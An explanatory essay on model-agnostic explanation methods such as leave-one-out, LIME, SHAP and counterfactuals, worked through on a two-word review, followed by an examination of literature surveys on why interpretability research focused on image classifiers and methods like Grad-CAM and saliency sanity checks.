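# Model-agnostic explanation beyond computer vision, and why interpretability research concentrated on image classifiers

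## What does it mean to explain a model from its inputs and outputs?

Model-agnostic explanation explains a machine-learning model's behaviour using only its inputs and outputs. An investigator changes the input, records how the output changes, and infers which parts of the input mattered. Because this doesn't depend on the model's internal workings, the same procedure can be used on a decision tree, a neural network or a commercial system that outsiders can only query. If a diagnostic model predicts flu for a patient, the explanation might be a short list of symptoms with numerical weights, where sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used this example to introduce LIME, which became one of the most widely used model-agnostic methods.

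The flu model is an example of supervised prediction. Engineers train such a model on examples labeled with the correct answer, and it returns one label or number for each new input. Many of the best-known explanation methods were developed around models of this type, often image classifiers. A generative model instead returns an output with many parts, such as an essay, an image or a recording. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards, and its output is a series of actions. Its policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation, makes a move that changes the situation, then selects again. We can ask why a classifier gave its output without further clarification, but for an essay or a long game, someone must first decide which part of the output to explain.

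### Basic distinctions

White-box methods need the model's weights, gradients or internal activations. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input value changes by a tiny amount. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) compares two model-agnostic methods, LIME and SHAP, with the white-box method SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of an image, computes a gradient heat map (a saliency map) for each copy and averages the maps, so it works only where gradients exist. Methods with different access to the model can still give similar explanations. Galinkin cites a proof by Agarwal and colleagues that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME for continuous data give the same explanation on average, provided both use the same random noise.

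An explanation can also be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. *Methods Overview* (Molnar, 2025) describes a procedure for both, in which an analyst samples data, alters it, collects the model's predictions and aggregates the results. To measure a feature's global importance, for example, the analyst can shuffle the age column in a table of patients, so that patients get one another's ages, and see how much the model's error rises. Neither kind of explanation can replace the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature with great influence overall may have none in a particular case, and vice versa.

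*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case of all.

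Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness by eye, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations than without does not establish faithfulness either. Their counterexample is a deliberately misleading system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. A related test measures an explanation's simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's output from the input and the explanation alone. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler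 than the model leaves something out, and a critic can always find an input where the omission shows.

### Leave-one-out removal

Much of what follows concerns four methods, and a two-word film review is enough to compare them. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not good" a score of 0.1 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The score rises to 0.9 when "not" is deleted, to 0.4 when "good" is deleted, and to 0.5 when both are.

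The simplest method deletes one part at a time and records the change. Writing $v(S)$ for the model's score when only the parts in the set $S$ remain, and $N$ for the set of all parts, the attribution to part $i$ is

$$a_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

For "not" this gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and for "good" it gives 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Both words lower the score, even "good", because the model scores "not good" lower than "not" alone. An input with $n$ parts requires $n + 1$ runs of the model, one on the original input and one on each altered version.

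Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to three recurrent neural networks that classified the sentiment of film reviews. They erased one word at a time and scored it by how much the probability of the correct label fell. (They also erased units inside the networks, which requires white-box access.) Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" had the highest scores. Negative scores were more instructive because they identified words that the network did better without. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive verdict, "bonehead" misled the most accurate of the three networks. Li and colleagues used such cases to sort the models' errors into types, including irony and insults meant as praise.

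Deleting one word at a time can miss words that affect the model's output. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word alone keeps the model's score high, deleting just one barely changes that score, so both words get an importance near zero.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes parts of an input in random combinations and then fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one near that input.

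1. Divide the input into parts a person can read, such as words, or patches of similar pixels in a picture.
2. Make a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a handful of the parts.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

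$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input and $g$ a candidate surrogate from a family $G$ of simple models. Each $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of $x$ were kept. The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between $x$ and $z$ grows, and the user chooses the width $\sigma$ to set how fast. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity; in the standard version it limits the surrogate to $K$ parts. Finding the best $K$ parts exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of the selected parts by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one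 prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

LIME's best demonstration used text. A classifier separated newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME explained its predictions with a short list of weighted words, which made it obvious that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out accuracy had not revealed this flaw in the data.

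The review "not good" has only four possible copies, and LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights them. Equal weights give "not" a coefficient of −0.45 and "good" +0.05. If each deleted word halves a copy's weight, the coefficients become about −0.57 and −0.07, which changes the sign for "good". The equal-weight surrogate also scores the actual review at 0.275, while the model scores it at 0.1, because the two words interact and no sum of separate word coefficients can reproduce all four scores. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) reviewed the many variants that try to repair such weaknesses, including explanations that change between runs. They counted more than 21,000 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025.

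### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a joint payout among players. Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* describes the version for models, in which the players are the feature values of one input and the payout is the prediction for that input minus the model's average prediction.

The calculation adds the parts one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. Since the credit depends on who arrives first, it averages over every possible order. The review has two orders. If "not" comes first, the score goes from 0.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.1, so "not" gets −0.1 and "good" gets −0.3. If "good" comes first, the score rises to 0.9 and then drops to 0.1, so "good" gets +0.4 and "not" gets −0.8. The averages are −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". The general formula for $n$ parts is

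$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change that part $i$ makes when it joins the set $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.80 | −0.30 | −1.10 |
| LIME, weight halved per deleted word | −0.57 | −0.07 | −0.63 |
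| LIME, equal weights | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Shapley values | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.40 |

The Shapley values add up to −0.4, the change in score from the empty review (0.5) to the real one (0.1). The leave-one-out scores add up to −1.1, but they aren't designed to sum to the total change. An editor who wants to know what will happen if she strikes the word "good" needs the leave-one-out score, which shows that the review's score will rise by 0.3. Someone who wants to divide the whole change from the empty review between the two words needs the Shapley values. They assign almost none of the change to "good", because the amount it raises the score on its own nearly cancels the amount it lowers the score after "not". Both results are valid because the questions differ. The Shapley sum is exact only for the full review and the empty one. Adding the Shapley value of "good" (+0.05) to 0.5 would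 give "good" alone a score of 0.55, but the model gives it 0.9.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their case for Shapley values on three requirements. Scores should sum to the output (local accuracy), an absent part should score zero, and a part's score should not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes more. Among explanations that add up separate scores for the parts, only Shapley values meet all three. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output when only the parts in $S$ are known.

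Computing Shapley values exactly takes many evaluations, because the formula uses the model's score on every possible set of parts, and $n$ parts form $2^n$ sets. Two words need four evaluations and twenty words need 1,048,576, whereas leave-one-out needs only 21 for twenty words. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which reduces this number, is in effect LIME with a particular set of weights, heaviest for copies that keep nearly all the parts or nearly none. A linear fit to all the copies with those weights returns the Shapley values, and a fit to a sample of copies estimates them. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that the same regression returns the leave-one-out scores when all the weight is on the original and the copies that lack a single part. Equal weights return the Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory, which equals the Shapley value when there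 are only two parts. The methods in the table are therefore the same calculation with different weights, and the choice among them depends on which altered inputs the user considers relevant.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have led to a different output, rather than assigning scores. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. She can act on this explanation or contest it without knowing anything about the model.

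To find such a statement, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered input $x'$ that brings the model's output close to a target $y'$ while staying near the original $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The search repeats with a larger $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. The distance $d$ is the sum of the absolute changes in each feature, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This measure favours counterfactuals that change only a few features. On a law-school dataset that coded race as 0 or 1, a cruder distance and an unconstrained search produced counterfactuals with values such as 0.3 for race. Once race was restricted to the two real values, the search changed the race of every Black student in the examples, which is evidence that the model's score depended on race. A counterfactual that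 leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the score is independent of race, because it shows only some of what the score depends on.

The definition of a counterfactual explanation uses only inputs and outputs. Wachter and colleagues used gradients to search for counterfactuals faster, but one could also search by trial and error. On images, the same search tends to find adversarial examples, in which changes too faint for a person to see flip the label. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the altered input must be realistic as well as close to the original, and that counterfactuals were not yet reliable for natural images.

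For text, the search for a counterfactual can work by deleting words. Li and colleagues trained a system to find the fewest words whose removal changes a classifier's decision. For "not good", removing "not" is enough and changes the score to 0.9. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which "The movie is not that bad" turns from positive to negative when "not" is removed. An input can have several counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues recommend offering more than one, because the nearest may involve something the person cannot change. Molnar considers counterfactuals better suited than LIME or SHAP scores to justifying a decision. A counterfactual reports the model's actual output for a stated input, whereas the scores are themselves a kind of model of its behavior.

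### The case for treating models as black boxes

In 2016, people usually dealt with opaque models by using transparent ones instead, such as short decision trees. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued against making this the rule, mainly because it can reduce accuracy. No short list of rules can handle the vocabulary of ordinary reviews, let alone negation, and images and sound are harder still. If the explanation is separate from the model, engineers can use whatever model works best.

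Separating the explanation from the model also allows the explanation to be fitted to its readers. Readers differ in what they can use: the paper mentions one setting in which people found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user worked patiently through 29,050. The explanation can also use units that the model does not. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain how two sentiment classifiers handled the sentence "This is not bad". One classifier counted single words, and the other was a neural network that represented the sentence as a list of uninterpretable numbers. LIME explained both in words, and for the network it gave positive weight to "not" and to "bad". The paper also argues that a team can replace its model and keep the kind of explanation its users have learned to read, and that a team choosing between two models can compare them on the same terms.

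The paper concedes that local explanations of a flexible model may contradict one another, because the model uses the same feature differently in different contexts, and that they are hard to combine into an explanation of the whole model. It also concedes that some legal or ethical settings require exact explanations, which rules out black boxes, and that user feedback is easier to build into a transparent model. It argues for model-agnostic methods mostly on the grounds that they are convenient and widely applicable, and does not establish that their explanations are faithful. Six years later, Galinkin judged LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad so unreliable that adopting them might be worse than having no explanation.

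### Three choices

Covert and colleagues found that 26 existing methods, including LIME and SHAP, all work by simulating the removal of parts of the input. The methods differ in how they summarise the results, and the table above shows four ways of doing so. The user of a removal method has to make three choices before summarising the results, and the explanation depends on each.

One choice in explaining a model from its inputs and outputs is what counts as a part of the input. Words and patches of pixels are common, and the choice limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

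Another choice is what to substitute for a removed part, since most models cannot accept an input with a part missing. The replacement, or baseline, may be a grey patch, a blur, a placeholder token, a value drawn from other examples or the output of a generative model. Covert and colleagues document all of these except the placeholder, which Knab and colleagues describe for text. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. If the empty review had scored 0.7 instead of 0.5, with the other three scores unchanged, the Shapley value of "good" would have been −0.05 instead of +0.05.

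The remaining choice is which number to explain. It might be the probability of the predicted label, the probability of the correct label, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, or the model's error over a whole dataset, which makes the explanation global. A classifier produces a suitable number with every output, but a language model that has written four paragraphs has produced a probability for each token, and an agent playing a game makes a separate choice at each move. To explain behaviour like this, one must first select or construct a number that represents it.

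## How much of the research has been about images?

The claim that explanation research concentrated on image classifiers is about both the input (images) and the task (choosing a label). Several published counts of the literature address one or the other, but their totals don't show how many papers dealt with both. The counts' results also differ because they cover different years and research communities.

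### New methods from 2014 to 2020

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers at twelve major computer-science conferences for words such as "explaining" and "interpretable". The search returned 606 papers published between 2014 and 2020. After discarding workshop papers, tutorials and papers on other subjects, they had 361 left, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. They recorded each paper's type of data, model, task and explanation, and a paper could count in more than one category.

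Of the 312 papers, 63% dealt with classification. Most (64%) explained single predictions, while only 30% gave global explanations of some property of the model. Another 49 papers applied or tested existing methods without introducing a new one, and 82% of these explained single predictions.

The evidence on images is weaker. Images, text and tables were the most common inputs, but Nauta and colleagues describe the data as diverse, and their sample includes work on recommender systems, search rankings, genomics and tonal music. Images dominated heat maps, which were one of the three most common types of explanation, so someone who knows the field mainly through heat maps is likely to overestimate how much of it concerns images.

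Only about 15% of the papers (47) offered a model-agnostic method, meaning one that its inventors said would work on any predictive model. The share of papers with methods that need only inputs and outputs is probably smaller. The model-agnostic category includes methods that explain a latent representation (a model's internal encoding of its input), as long as any model could have supplied it, and someone who can only query a model does not have that encoding. Most of the papers explained particular kinds of model, most often neural networks, which featured in 75% of the sample.

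Nauta and colleagues warn that their choice of conferences may have strongly influenced the figures for tasks. It may have affected the figures for data types too. Two of the twelve conferences specialise in computer vision (CVPR and ICCV) and only one in language (ACL), which favours images over text. The title search may have had the opposite effect, because it missed papers on heat maps whose titles mention only "saliency". The sample contains only eight papers from 2014 and 2015 and grows sharply in 2018, so it mostly describes the few years before chatbots became widespread.

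### Machine-learning conferences from 2023 to 2025

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to survey more recent work. They collected papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading general machine-learning conferences, whose abstracts contained words such as "explainable" or "interpretability". Gemini judged which of these were mainly about explaining models, then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 that were. On average, 46% of the papers claimed to demonstrate applications in computer vision, 26% in language, and under 1% in speech or audio.

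Vision was the most common subject at all six conferences, but its lead varied widely. The table lists the conferences in chronological order, along with the share of papers on mechanistic interpretability, white-box research that tries to identify the computations inside a network.

| Conference | Vision applications | Language applications | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 45% | 11% | 8% |
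| NeurIPS 2023 | 58% | 23% | 18% |
| ICLR 2024 | 38% | 32% | 20% |
| ICML 2024 | 47% | 32% | 17% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 44% | 23% | 23% |
| ICLR 2025 | 44% | 34% | 30% |

The gap between vision and language narrowed from one edition to the next at ICML and NeurIPS and widened slightly at ICLR. Two editions of each conference are too few to establish a trend, and some samples are small. The percentages imply that ICML 2023 supplied only about 38 papers, so its 11% for language is four papers. The overall figures of 46% and 26% weight ICML 2023 the same as ICLR 2025, which supplied about 160 papers. Weighting the conferences by size leaves vision at 46% and raises language to about 28%.

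To check the language model's accuracy, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions about particular papers themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere between 70% and 96%. The sample also covers each of the 20 questions only about once on average, so it gives almost no evidence of the model's accuracy on the vision question. Random mistakes are unlikely to have created vision's lead, because they pull every percentage towards 50% and would have raised the lower figure for language more than the figure for vision.

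The definitions are a bigger problem than the errors. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted models that combine vision and language, such as systems that answer written questions about photographs, only as vision. Vision applications also include tasks other than classification, such as generating images. The share of papers about image classifiers must therefore be lower than 46%. At least a quarter of the papers showed no application in vision, language or speech, and no question covered tables, time series or agents.

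### Comparing vision and language conferences

A share of 46% would suggest that explanation researchers were unusually drawn to images only if vision made up a smaller share of machine learning papers as a whole. The counts from the general conferences don't include that baseline, but a smaller check by Moshkovitz and colleagues allows a rough comparison. They applied the same procedure to the 2025 editions of CVPR, a vision conference, and ACL, a language conference. They identified 79 explanation papers among the 2,871 accepted at CVPR (2.8%) and 108 among the 1,978 accepted at ACL (5.5%). By this measure, explanation made up about twice as large a share of language research as of vision research in 2025.

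The two communities also favoured different methods.

| Share of explanation papers | General conferences | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision applications | 46% | 100% | 13% |
| Language applications | 26% | 0% | 77% |
| Mainly explaining black-box models after training | 25% | 15% | 31% |
| Mainly attribution or saliency maps | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Mainly mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 8% | 27% |

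Attribution and saliency maps had a larger share at the vision conference, which is consistent with these methods having developed mainly around images. But the language conference had about twice the share of papers on explaining black-box models after training, the category closest to model-agnostic explanation. That category is broader, since an investigator can treat a model as a black box and still use its gradients. These percentages come from small samples (the 8% for mechanistic interpretability at CVPR is only about six papers), and Moshkovitz and colleagues present the exercise as a check on their main results.

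This division between communities is older than the current language models. In *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* (2021), Peter Hase and Owen Shen observed that vision, language and general machine learning had largely separate literatures on interpretability. A survey's estimate of how much of the research concerns images therefore depends heavily on which of these literatures it samples. Hase and Shen also thought there were few papers on reinforcement-learning agents given the subject's importance.

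### Healthcare

Medicine is a useful contrast because its data include patient records as well as scans. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) sorted studies by the data their systems used:

| Type of data | Studies |
|---|---|
| Tables | 35 |
| Images | 27 |
| Time series | 12 |
| Video | 8 |
| Graphs | 7 |
| Text | 4 |
| Audio | 1 |

The review lists 82 different studies, some of them under more than one data type. Eight count as both tables and time series because they used raw health records and showed users how a patient's condition developed over time. Of the 82 studies, 43% used tables and 33% used images. Images and video together account for 35 studies, the same number as tables, so images are still prominent in this field. Only four studies used text, which is much rarer here than at the machine-learning conferences.

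The review covers only research that evaluated explanations with users, so it can't show which kinds of data developers designed the methods for. It does show that the share of research about images at machine-learning conferences is a poor guide to the share in an applied field. A method that works well on photographs may be of little use to a hospital whose model uses blood-test results and patients' ages.

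### Language models lead research on model internals

Within mechanistic interpretability, the emphasis has moved to language. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) noted that most of the work had covered just three families of models, two for text and one, convolutional networks, for images. The conference counts fit this description, since mechanistic papers made up more than three times as large a share of explanation papers at ACL as at CVPR. Their share also rose between editions at all three general conferences, reaching 30% at ICLR 2025.

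Sonia Joseph and colleagues (2025) built *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for studying the internals of image and video models, because vision research largely lacked the shared software and ready-trained components that had helped research on language models. In earlier work on heat maps, by contrast, researchers often adapted methods for images to other kinds of data.

People who use explanations may not have followed researchers in turning to model internals. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, most of them academics, about a recent project. In that project, 71% had used attribution, 26% counterfactual explanations and 12% mechanistic interpretability. The sample is small and does not represent practitioners in general, but it suggests that the older methods remained in wide use after they had stopped being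 the main subject of new papers.

### Which version of the claim holds

There is stronger evidence that research concentrated on classification than that it concentrated on images. Most of the methods in the conference papers of 2014 to 2020 were for classifiers, and most explained one prediction at a time, but images were only one of several common inputs. At the general machine-learning conferences of 2023 to 2025, vision was the most common area of application but accounted for less than half of the papers. Images were not the main focus of user-centred research in healthcare, where tables were the most common input, or of recent mechanistic interpretability, which has concentrated on language models.

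The evidence on model-agnostic methods is indirect, because they made up at most 15% of the earlier sample and the main figures for data types cover all explanation methods together. Nauta and colleagues have published their classification of all 312 papers, so someone could count the model-agnostic ones separately by data type and task.

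## Why did image classifiers attract so much of the work?

Researchers seldom say why they chose to explain image classifiers, so most of the evidence comes indirectly from the motives mentioned in their papers and the models, data and tests they used. Six causes are plausible. Deep learning succeeded early on images and produced networks that anyone could download. A classifier returns a single score for each label. Gradients and blurring work well on pixels, people can check a heat map at a glance, and image datasets came with boxes around objects that could be used to test explanations. Vision researchers and language researchers also seldom cited one another. In a lecture on the field's first decade, Fong (2022) dated heat maps to 2013–2019 and feature visualisation (pictures of what part of a network responds to) to 2013–2018. She described the work as focused mainly on convolutional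 networks, which scan an image with small learned filters.

### Success on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs. In its annual competition, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a convolutional network won with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) gave this success as the reason for their work in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wrote that nobody knew why the networks were so accurate, and that designers could improve them only by trial and error.Zeiler and Fergus's visualizations of the winning design showed that its first-layer filters missed patterns of medium coarseness. They shrank those filters from 11 pixels wide to 7, halved the step between filter positions, and got a more accurate classifier.

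Zeiler and Fergus trained their network for 12 days on one graphics card. A few years later, researchers could download a trained network instead. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took a network called VGG-16 from a public repository, and Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used a copy of Inception v3 that Google distributed with its software. Researchers still use VGG-16, as in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026). The papers document only that researchers shared networks, but it is reasonable to infer that availability determined what they studied, since a shared network made it easy to compare a new method with older ones.

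### A single score to explain

A classifier has one output for each category, so it is obvious which number to explain. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out this advantage in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Earlier researchers had visualised networks trained without labels, and one group had needed a separate set of labelled pictures to find the unit that responded to a given kind of object.

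Simonyan and colleagues introduced gradient saliency for these networks. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score for category $c$ on image $I$. Close to a particular image $I_0$, a linear function approximates the score:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The size of each entry in $w$ shows how strongly a tiny change to the corresponding pixel value would affect the score. A colour pixel has three values, and the saliency map uses the largest of the three sizes. Producing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, the same operation that computes gradients during training.

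The same gradients can also produce a global explanation. To visualise a category, Simonyan and colleagues searched for an image that the network scores highly:

$$\arg\max_{I}\; S_c(I)-\lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2 .$$

The search starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the category's raw score, while the second term keeps the pixel values small. It uses the raw score rather than the category's probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other categories fall.

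Zeiler and Fergus instead visualised features by choosing a strong activation inside the network and running the network's operations in reverse to recover the pattern of pixels that had caused it. These reconstructions showed that one group of units, which responded to seemingly unrelated photographs, was detecting grass in the background.

### Pixels that can change a little or disappear

If someone makes a pixel slightly brighter, the result is still an image, so a gradient with respect to that pixel has a direct meaning. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way. Language models convert tokens into lists of numbers, which do have gradients, but a small change to those numbers usually doesn't correspond to any word. It is also easier to remove part of an image than part of a text, because a photograph with a blurred patch is still recognisably a photograph. These advantages follow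 from how the methods work, but they are not documented as researchers' reasons for choosing images.

Occlusion uses this tolerance. To test whether a classifier recognised an object or only its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball". This is the leave-one-out method applied to patches of an image, and it needs only the model's outputs.

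Their other examples show that a strong activation is not enough to establish that a feature influenced the label, which is why examining a classifier's outputs can be more informative than examining its internal activations. In a picture of a car, the most active feature in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on a wheel. In another picture, the most active feature responded to people's faces, but the output depended on the dog.

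### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju and colleagues developed, combines gradients with internal activations. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a set of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid (14 × 14 cells for VGG-16) that records how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Write $A_k(p)$ for the value of feature map $k$ in cell $p$. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the category's score $S_c$ over the map's $Z$ cells, then adds up the weighted maps cell by cell:

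$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(p)},\qquad L_c(p)=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k\,A_k(p)\Bigr).$$

Taking the maximum replaces negative totals with zero, so the result $L_c$ shows only regions that count in favour of the category. Suppose two feature maps have weights 2 and −1. A cell where their values are 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A cell with values 1 and 4 gets 2 − 4 = −2, which becomes 0. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image gives the heat map.

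| Method | What it computes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Change in the score when a square covers part of the image | Outputs only |
| Gradient saliency | Effect of a tiny change to each pixel | White-box: gradients |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last layer's feature maps | White-box: gradients and activations |
| Feature visualisation by optimisation | An image that maximises a category's score | White-box: gradients |
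| Feature visualisation by reversal | Pixels that caused a chosen activation | White-box: weights and activations |

Only occlusion is model-agnostic. Someone without access to the model's internals could estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time and querying the model again, but a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Selvaraju and colleagues treated occlusion as the standard for faithfulness. They compared heat maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images and found weak rank correlations of 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative values at each layer on the way back.

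Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to systems that caption photographs or answer questions about them. For captions, they explained the log probability of the whole caption. The question-answering systems usually chose from about 1,000 fixed answers, so the method could treat each answer as a category. In both cases they first reduced the task to a single number, which supports the view that classifiers attracted researchers partly because they already produce a score to explain.

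### Object boxes as an answer key

The ImageNet competition also had a localisation task, in which programs had to draw a box around the object they had named, and this gave explanation methods a public score. Simonyan and colleagues turned their saliency maps into boxes and entered the 2013 contest. Their network had learned only from labels, and its error rate with five guesses per image was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but their own entry from the previous year had scored 50.0% even though it had used boxes in training. Grad-CAM later improved on gradient saliency, with an error rate of 56.5% compared with 61.1% on the same network, with one guess per image.

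A bounding box shows where the object is, which may differ from what the network used. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heat map will highlight the water and score badly on a localisation test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared five explanation methods on 11 networks, using chest X-rays and photographs of pets on which people had outlined the relevant area. In most comparisons, larger networks did not produce better maps. Some networks predicted accurately even though almost none of the attribution fell inside the outlined area. A localisation score cannot show whether the maps were wrong or the networks relied on something outside the outline.

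### Judging heat maps by eye

Heat maps were persuasive from the start. According to *Salience Maps*, course notes from the Bau Lab, the occlusion maps of 2013 were a surprise because it had been far from clear that a "dog" classifier would depend on any small part of a picture. The maps also make sense to people outside the field. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, uses saliency maps by Simonyan and colleagues to illustrate its explanation of interpretability.

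Heat maps can reveal faults in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it was 82% accurate on new pictures. Grad-CAM heat maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%.

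But a map can look correct even when the model misclassifies the image. In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network assigned a probability of over 99.99% to "airliner". Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still located the animals. The researchers presented this as a strength of the method, but someone who saw only those maps would not know that the network had given both labels almost no probability.

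### The weight-randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues wrote that visual appeal had often guided the design of saliency methods, and they devised two tests that don't depend on it. In the weight-randomisation test, they computed a heat map for a trained network, replaced its learned weights with random numbers, cumulatively from the output layer to the input layer, and computed the map again. A map that depends on what the network learned should change. In the other test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network to memorise them. It reached over 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains the relationship between images and labels should differ between this network and a properly trained one.

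"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran its tests on ImageNet photographs, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, failed the weight test because their maps barely changed even when the weights in every layer were random. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit, so a person could easily have accepted them as explanations.

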